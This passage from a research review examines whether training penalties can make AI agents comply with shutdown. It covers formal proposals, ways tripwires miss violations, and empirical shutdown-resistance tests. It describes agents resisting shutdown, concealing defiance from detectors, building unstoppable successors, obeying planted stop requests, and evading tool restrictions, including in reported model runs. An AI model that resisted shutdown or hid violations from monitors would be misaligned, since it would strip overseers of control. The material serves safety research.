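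DReST also doesn't solve the problem of successors. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its defenders acknowledged that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create others that resist shutdown. But exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its attempts to create resistant ones, so people would probably notice the attempts.

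### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever a longer run would let them do more good. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51 instead of 100. The agent still scores perfectly on usefulness, because that measure compares it only with other policies for runs of the same length.

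Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. However, it is at most half of the best possible result when the agent chooses evenly between two lengths. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ would still be useful because it pursues its goals as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. They plan to test this.

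The same objection applies with more force to a strict ban on delaying shutdown. An agent under such a ban, or under an exact penalty that enforces it, would never press the delay button and would always collect 2. Whether that is a loss depends on who controls the delay. If operators are happy to give the agent more time, the rule can let the agent ask them for it, and a penalty can exempt the delays they approve. DReST does not distinguish approved delays from unapproved ones, so a neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time.

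## Violations that the penalty does not register

An exemption for approved delays works only if the training system can distinguish them from unapproved ones. More generally, every result that equates a penalty with a constraint assumes that the penalised event is the forbidden event, but in practice the two can differ.

Let $M(\pi)$ be the expected number of violations that the tripwire registers, while $N(\pi)$ still counts all of them. Training maximises $J(\pi) - p\,M(\pi)$, so the penalty coefficient $p$ has to exceed

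$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{M(\pi)}$$

for every violating policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is again the best policy that never violates.

A gap of definition exists when the designer's definition of a violation omits an act that the rule forbids. A policy that commits this act can then earn more than $\pi_0$ while $M = 0$, so neither a finite penalty coefficient nor a hard constraint of $M = 0$ rules it out.

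A detection gap occurs when the tripwire sometimes misses an act that fits the definition. Any chance of detection makes $M$ positive, so the constraint $M = 0$ would still exclude the act. But a penalty has to grow as the chance of detection shrinks in order to deter the act.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, try to define good shutdown behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it. Their running example is a chatbot that maximises the time a person spends talking to it. It might talk the person out of leaving, or open a new chat window after the person asks it to stop. In their model the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The system then either shuts down, along with any agents it has created, or keeps running. They set three requirements:

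- *Obedience.* If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability one.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility for the human than shutting it down. The agent's policy must ensure this with probability one.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

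Caution is required because an agent could make itself indispensable. If shutting it down would cause great harm, even a vigilant human would have no reason to request a shutdown.

An agent that meets all three requirements gives the human non-negative expected utility. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human requests shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has non-negative expected utility by the caution requirement.

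An obedient agent would comply with any shutdown request, including those the human would never make. A count of ignored requests measures something weaker, because an agent that never receives a request can't ignore one. To measure obedience fully, developers would have to issue requests at times when they have no reason to.

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into an algorithm, which maximises the task reward $R$ under three constraints:

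$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \mathbb{E}[R]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \Pr(\text{the human is vigilant}) = 1,\\
& \Pr(\text{shutdown} \mid \text{a request, whatever prompted it}) = 1,\\
& \mathbb{E}[U \text{ if the system shuts down}] \ge 0,
\end{aligned}$$

where $U$ is the human's utility. If any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns one that does. The hard part is evaluating them.

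| Constraint | What the designer must be able to compute |
|---|---|
| Obedience | What counts as shutdown, including for other agents the system has created, and what the system would do after a request at any time |
| Vigilance | The human's true utility, what the human knows, and what the agent will do if it continues |
| Caution | The human's true utility and the effects of shutting down |

Carey and Everitt concede that this is awkward, because a designer who had the human's true utility function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown rule. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and penalising large or irreversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short of vigilance with probability one.

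Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, so it is the easiest of the three to penalise. But "shutdown" still needs a definition, because cutting the power could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents.

Caution would be difficult to enforce with a penalty even with the right utility function. It limits an average that can be positive or negative, so good outcomes in some runs can offset bad ones in others. Average harmlessness scores for language models have the same problem.

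The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could meet all three requirements while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good.

### Successor agents

A penalty for ignoring shutdown requests isn't triggered when an agent removes its ability to obey before any request arrives. In Carey's game, an agent compensated for shutdown would still avoid states with a working button if doing so brought a trivial gain. For an equally small gain, such as putting the hardware to another use, it would remove the parts it needs to shut down or build successors that can't be shut down.

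Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the designers made serious mistakes elsewhere.

Carey and Everitt analyse a method called causal indifference that penalises unstoppable successors directly. It scores each policy in two hypothetical worlds, one where no request comes and one where a request does:

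$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid \text{no request}] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid \text{request}].$$

Here $R_N$ is the task reward, and $R_S$ is $-k$ if anything is still running after the request and 0 otherwise. The agent can't reduce the penalty by making requests less likely, because the second world always contains a request.

For example, suppose an agent gains 4 units of reward by leaving the stop function out of a successor, and a stop request arrives in 1% of runs. An ordinary penalty for ignoring a request would have to exceed 400, even before counting the reward the successor gains by continuing to run. With causal indifference, any $k$ above 4 is enough.

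Carey and Everitt prove that some finite $k$ makes the agent meet all three of their requirements. The proof assumes that some policy is obedient and that, for every large enough $k$, the best policy already ensures vigilance and caution. It therefore shows that the penalty is exact for obedience, but not that the penalty produces vigilance or caution.

### What Holtman's penalty charges for

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) penalises situations instead of acts. The paper's simulated agent runs a car factory, earning 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 for each petrol car. A compensating term, similar to utility indifference, removes the agent's incentive to influence when people press the button, but also its incentive to protect equipment that it will need only after the press.

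Holtman subtracts 10,000 at any step where an agent with the post-press goal, starting from the current state, could expect a total value below 5. The factory can build ten electric cars per step, so 5 is half a step's output. The penalty applies when the agent loses the ability to do the post-press job at a minimal level, not when it ignores the button, lobbies against it or resists in any other way.

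In one simulation, the agent could give up one car to save its electric production line from a later breakdown, and it did so only with the penalty. In another, it could build a second petrol line controlled by either a stoppable or an unstoppable sub-agent, at the same price. Without the penalty it was indifferent between them, and with the penalty it chose the stoppable one. An unstoppable line would lose 20 per step after the press, more than the 10 the main line could earn.

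The penalty misses other unstoppable sub-agents. Holtman's example is one that builds only petrol engines. The post-press goal counts finished cars, so an endless supply of engines never triggers the penalty. A small enough car line would not trigger it either. If an unstoppable line built four petrol cars per step, it would lose 8 per step, but the factory as a whole would still net 2. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed end to the run, that gives a discounted total of 20, well above the minimum of 5.

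Holtman considers penalising unstoppable sub-agents directly, but notes that the designer would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman relies instead on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want sub-agents they can redirect.

The guarantee for the whole design has several conditions:

- The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact.
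- Neither the rewards nor the rest of the world depend on which reward function the agent is running.
- The environment doesn't force the agent into the penalised states.
- Engineers build the button so that tampering with it uses up resources.

Holtman also assumes that the agent's sensors are accurate.

A second penalty in the same paper shows that a large enough gain can outweigh even a very large penalty. The simulated agent would give up its compensating term in exchange for six extra petrol cars. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent required 5,006. Holtman warns that too large a penalty could make an agent devote extensive resources to guarding against remote hazards such as meteorites, or give in to threats that aren't very credible.

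Inspecting successors before they run has limits too. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate the rules. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, so a tripwire could in principle check a successor's behaviour for that many steps.

### Making other routes pointless

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids having to list every way around a shutdown request. In the paper's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer penalises only refusing requests, the agent detours to press the button. The designer could penalise that too, but a more capable agent may find ways around requests that nobody thought to list.

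Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without losing reward, so that it gains nothing from preventing them in ways that would reduce its reward. The reward for an action is the value the agent would expect if it took that action *and* refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose the target is worth 10, taking the detour reduces that by 0.5, and a shutdown request comes half the time. With a penalty large enough to deter refusal, going straight to the target is worth 5 and the detour is worth 9.5. Under Hudson's reward, going straight while accepting requests is worth $10 + \delta$, and the detour is worth at most $9.5 + \delta$. Any positive bonus is enough, however much the agent would lose from shutdown.

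However, if preventing a request carries no penalty, it ties with the intended behaviour, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to every way of preventing one. The agent also has to predict accurately what would happen if it refused. To cover successors, Hudson assumes that the designer knows which actions create agents without the same property, and this assumption brings back the problem of definition.

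### Can training instil a general aversion?

If training penalises a neural network for many kinds of interference with a shutdown button, the network might learn to avoid interference in general, including kinds that training never penalised.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley doubts that developers could rely on a penalty to stop an agent from manipulating its shutdown button. He imagines an agent that loses reward whenever it blocks someone's access to the button. After enough training it stops doing so, but developers can't tell whether it has become averse to manipulating the button in general or only to the methods that training covered. There seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, so the agent may well learn a set of specific aversions rather than a general one.

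Part of the difficulty is that what counts as "resisting shutdown" depends on what people want, as the distinction between satisfying and manipulating users shows. In his later paper on POST, Thornley argues that this complexity makes four familiar problems worse: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, nobody can check what it has learned, and it may start working against its developers during training.

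Thornley also worries that the aversion may be too weak, holding throughout training but failing when the agent finds an unusually valuable opportunity. Such an aversion corresponds to a penalty that exceeds every gain available in training but not every gain available later.

An online essay gives an example of how learning a slightly wrong lesson could matter. Suppose that repairing a shutdown button requires connecting ten wires, but the agent has learned an impulse that is fully satisfied by connecting nine. An agent that gains from running longer has a strong reason to stop at nine. An agent that is neutral about run length doesn't, so the same mistake in training would probably do less harm. But a neutral agent could still block the button by accident, for example by building a lemonade stand on top of it because it's a good place to sell lemonade. A tripwire designed to detect only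 deliberate interference would miss this.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. He thinks Thornley hasn't shown that they are.

Thorstad also disputes an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the training situations, which leaves behaviour in new situations unconstrained. Thorstad objects that current models already apply learned concepts to new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. A model could likewise work out that it should honour an unfamiliar kind of shutdown request.

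This is a good answer to Krakovna and Kramar, but Thornley claims only that developers can't be confident the aversion is general, and Thorstad accepts that generalisation is imperfect. A model can also understand manipulation without avoiding it. If the tripwire misses some kinds of manipulation, training will reinforce them whenever they increase reward, and a model that understands manipulation well could learn which kinds go undetected. However, a model that already has a broad aversion before the penalties begin will rarely try them, so training will have few chances to reinforce them.

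### Violations that go unnoticed

Even a perfect definition of a violation doesn't help if the tripwire fails to detect it. Undetected violations happen during training but go unpunished, which is a different problem from violations being too rare to appear in a training sample.

If the tripwire detects one violation in five, a penalty of $p$ reduces the agent's reward by only $p/5$ on average. For the agent that gains 10 by ignoring a stop request, the threshold for deterrence therefore rises from 10 to 50. As long as the detection rate is fixed and known, the designer can correct for it by multiplying the penalty by five.

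The correction fails if the agent can affect the detection rate. Suppose the agent can cut the rate from one in five to one in fifty by giving up 3 units of reward. With a penalty of 60, open defiance is worth $10 - 60/5 = -2$, so the penalty deters it. Concealed defiance is worth $10 - 3 - 60/50 = 5.8$, so the agent ignores the shutdown request and hides that it did so.

| Penalty | Open defiance | Concealed defiance | Best choice | Requests with a registered violation |
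|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.8 | Defy openly | 20% |
| 60 | −2 | 5.8 | Defy and conceal | 2% |
| 200 | −30 | 3 | Defy and conceal | 2% |
| 400 | −70 | −1 | Comply | 0% |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 60 cuts registered violations by 90%, but the agent still ignores every shutdown request. Developers who tracked only registered violations would think training had nearly succeeded.

In general, if a method of defiance reduces the agent's reward by $c$ and the tripwire detects it with probability $d$, the penalty must exceed $(10 - c)/d$ for every method available. Here the threshold is $7/0.02 = 350$. If the agent could avoid detection entirely while losing less than 10 in reward, no finite penalty would work.

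An adjustable multiplier with a limit of zero would eventually pass 350, because each registered violation raises it. But concealment becomes more rewarding than open defiance once the multiplier reaches about 17. With a step size of 1, it would then take about 16,700 concealed violations to raise the multiplier to 350.

False alarms make the problem worse. If the tripwire also penalises 2% of the requests that the agent obeys, a concealed violation has the same expected penalty as compliance, so concealment is 7 units better however large the penalty is.

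Random audits can restore a finite threshold. Suppose developers examine one request in ten thoroughly enough to always reach the right verdict, and use the ordinary tripwire for the rest. A concealed violation is then 10 percentage points more likely to be penalized than compliance is, so any penalty above $7/0.1 = 70$ deters it. This works only if the agent can't predict which requests the developers will audit.

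## What shutdown tests of trained models show

A tripwire that catches every violation can still penalise only those that occur in training. If two policies choose the same actions in every state the agent visits there, they earn the same rewards and penalties, so their training scores are equal whatever the penalty coefficient. Yet one may obey an unfamiliar kind of stop request while the other ignores it. A hard constraint that applies only during training has the same limitation. A filter on the running system avoids it if the filter recognises the forbidden action in its new form.

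### Many goals fit the same training

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Everything that had happened in training fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this idea to shutdown. They assume that a trained agent maximises some reward function, and that training picks this function at random from all those under which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Nothing it can reach from there occurred in training. The argument has three steps:

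1. Take any goal under which shutting down is the best choice. The agent enters the shutdown state once, so it collects that state's reward once.
2. Find another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of the shutdown state. If the agent is patient enough for the repeated visits to count for more than a single visit, it now does better by avoiding shutdown.
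3. Neither state occurred in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data exactly as well as the original.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can enter a working state at the next step and stay there. Its discounted visits to that state then total 10. If shutdown is worth 5 and each step of work is worth 0.4, shutdown is the better option, because working is worth only 4 in total. If the two rewards are swapped, working is worth 50 and shutdown only 0.4.

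With $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different counterparts that oppose it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, or 90% for nine states, therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The counting method comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which applies it to many kinds of decision-making, including some that are far from optimal.

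The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, which matters here because a penalty is a negative reward. Suppose shutdown is worth −1 and each step of work is worth −5. Swapping the two values makes shutdown worth −5 and each step of work −1, but a long stretch of work can still total −10, so the agent still shuts down. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent whose learned goal includes penalties for unfamiliar states.

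Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random. If it were, he points out, an agent in a new situation would have at most an even chance of acting well, however much relevant experience it had, and that chance would fall as its options increased. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but says the theorem does nothing to establish this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that results based on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to general claims about power-seeking.

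The objection undermines the 90% figure, since neural networks don't pick goals at random. But the training score still doesn't determine what the agent does in new situations, which was the first half of the argument. The agent's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch the problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

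The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad's summary. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

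Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a stricter measure of compliance. The model counted as complying only if it immediately fetched the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Saving its results first counted as a failure. Each version of the experiment had 1,000 runs.

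| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and to keep fetching problems | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems. Gemini also often treated the notice as possibly part of a puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the original test gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but didn't claim that its instructions would work in general.

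A critic replied in the online discussion that the models may still reason that shutdown gets in the way of their goals, but give more weight to explicit instructions. If so, developers would need a new instruction for every harmful action that serves a goal. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict full compliance with a clear instruction.

For a shutdown rule, the first row of the table matters as much as the last two, because operators may forget to tell the agent that shutdown takes priority, or may say so unclearly. A training penalty would have to make the agent stop in those cases too.

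### ShutdownMod

A single set of maths problems is a narrow test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test. The software cuts the record off, inserts a request to stop, and gives the edited record to a model. The software blocks any further work on the task, so the test records what the model tries to do.

The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (hard command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Each of seven models received six wordings of the request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

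The models could stop, defer, reject the shutdown request, or first ask for a check of its digital signature to confirm that it came from their operator. Without this check, a model may refuse to stop only because it suspects that someone else sent the request.

The models failed to comply, by deferring, refusing or trying to carry on working, in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates exclude replies that registered neither a decision nor any work, often because they were empty or in the wrong format. If those are counted too, the models failed to stop in 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3% of tests. Some of the non-compliance was probably a mistake. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a usable label, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for deferring.

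Failure rates also varied widely around the averages. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat, its failure rate was 18.2% for a plain request to stop and 1% for a message that the task had been cancelled. Timing also affected the rate, but not in a consistent direction. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% when the message came near the start of a record to 2.9% when it came near the end, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

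Models sometimes failed to comply with a shutdown request even after confirming its signature. On SWE-chat, Qwen received confirmation in about 90% of tests and failed to comply in 5.4% of the confirmed cases. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed a request but delayed shutting down because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one.

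In most non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing the request. Only 17% of these responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench formally deferred or rejected it, so a tripwire that detected only explicit refusals would have missed most violations.

### Real requests and planted ones

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any way to verify the stop request, which arrived as plain text that anyone could have written. They planned 300 tests per model on each benchmark. In a further test, they hid a stop request in files and query results that the model read during a Terminal-Bench task. The correct response in that test was to ignore the request.

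The runs with and without verification treat malformed replies differently, so the table also gives a stricter count that includes every failure to stop. All figures are for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliant, with verification | Did not stop, with verification | Did not stop, without verification | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
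| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Verification helped every model except DeepSeek, which stopped far less often with it. Most of DeepSeek's failures were replies that registered nothing, so the more complicated response format may be the cause.

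Without verification, the models that were most obedient to real requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with a planted one. A penalty for ignoring requests pushes an agent towards this second error. Suppose the agent gains 10 by continuing and thinks there is a probability $s$ that a stop request is genuine. If it pays a penalty of $p$ only for ignoring genuine requests, continuing is worth $10 - ps$, so the agent stops whenever

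$$s > \frac{10}{p}.$$

With a penalty of 20, the agent stops if the request is more likely than not to be genuine. With a penalty of 1,000, it stops if there is more than a 1% chance that the request is genuine, so almost anyone who can get it to read their text can halt its work. A hard ban on ignoring genuine requests would make it stop at the slightest possibility. Raising the penalty above 10 made no further difference in the earlier example because the agent knew that the request was authorised. A reliable signature check restores that knowledge by making $s$ close to 1 for real requests and close to 0 for forgeries.

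The trade-off is weaker than the table suggests, however. All the planted requests used a single wording, in which a human overseer ordered an emergency halt. Fable 5 stopped 48 times out of 50 when it received this wording as a direct request, but only once in 32 when the request was hidden in data. DeepSeek stopped 50 times out of 50 for direct requests and 5 times out of 32 for hidden ones. Both models could evidently use the position of the text to help identify its source. Fable 5's poor overall score comes largely from another wording, which warned that it had nearly used up its token budget and then ordered it to terminate. It failed to stop in 70% of those tests.

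### What zero observed violations prove

Fable 5 had no recorded violations in 3,000 signed requests on Terminal-Bench. Its true rate can't be exactly zero, because a softmax policy gives every response some probability, but the test does limit how high the rate could be. If violations occur independently with probability $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence bound:

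$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 0.1% for 3,000 independent tests and about 0.3% for the 1,000 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro followed Google DeepMind's clarified instructions.

But the 3,000 tests were not independent. They came from 50 tasks, each used 60 times, and a model that stops at one point in a task will probably stop at the next. If every test of a task gave the same result, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the bound would be about 6%. The effective number of independent tests lies between 50 and 3,000. Statisticians often estimate it by dividing the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tests per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 60$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 435 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.7%. More tests of the same 50 tasks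 would barely lower the bound, so lowering it much further would require new tasks.

Biyani and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which accounts for correlation between results from the same task. But when a model has no violations, every resample also has none, so the interval contains only zero. They warn that this doesn't establish that the risk is zero.

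An upper bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Models may behave better or worse if they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the evaluation made them worse.

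Using real records may make tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The ratings averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat, 0.81 for real deployment transcripts, and 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks.

### Interference before any request

ShutdownMod tests whether an agent obeys requests to stop. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that persuaded its operators never to make such a request would get a perfect score.

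Some tasks in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) come closer to testing interference. In one, the agent has to preserve a machine-learning run before a cost-control system terminates it. The agent can either save a checkpoint and ask for an extension or disable the shutdown controls. In another, it has to finish some analyses before the machine it is working on goes out of service. The remaining tasks offer shortcuts such as taking another team's budget.

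Across seven tasks and ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the legitimate route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that usually leaves its controls alone may therefore do so because it has another way to finish the task. A penalty that was large enough when the legitimate route was open could be too small when that route is blocked, because the agent then gains the whole value of the task from the violation.

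*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar workarounds outside shutdown tests. In some cases, Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. None of the four kinds of behaviour listed involved resisting shutdown, but a model that evades a tool limit is treating a restriction as an obstacle to its task, as is a model that evades an off-switch.

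Making the stakes clearer doesn't always prevent harmful actions. In a separate assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the incidents, however, Claude tried to stop the task of its own accord.

### Isolating the effect of a penalty

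None of these tests isolates the effect of a training penalty. They compare finished models that differ in size, data and training methods, or the same model under different instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol's low violation rate might come from penalties for ignoring stop requests, from general training in following instructions, or from something else.

The DReST experiments varied the training reward, but they rewarded neutrality about run length instead of penalising violations. Hudson also compared objectives directly, in a small gridworld based on an earlier test of whether agents accept interruption. Agents with the modified goal usually behaved as intended, while agents with the other goals almost never did. In another experiment, a language model had to write code that passed a series of tests. The model tried to avoid shutdown so that it could cheat on the tests, but it stopped doing so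 when the prompt described the modified goal. Because only the prompt changed, this experiment doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

For a direct test, developers would train several copies of one model on the same tasks and stop requests, changing only the penalty coefficient. They would measure obedience, interference and usefulness in situations left out of training. A copy trained with no penalty would show how obedient the model already was without it. Pandit and colleagues used a similar design to compare cost models and objectives, but they studied harmful responses.

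Such an experiment would need many different tasks because violations are so rare. Developers would need about 4,700 independent tests of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in violations from 1% to 0.5%.
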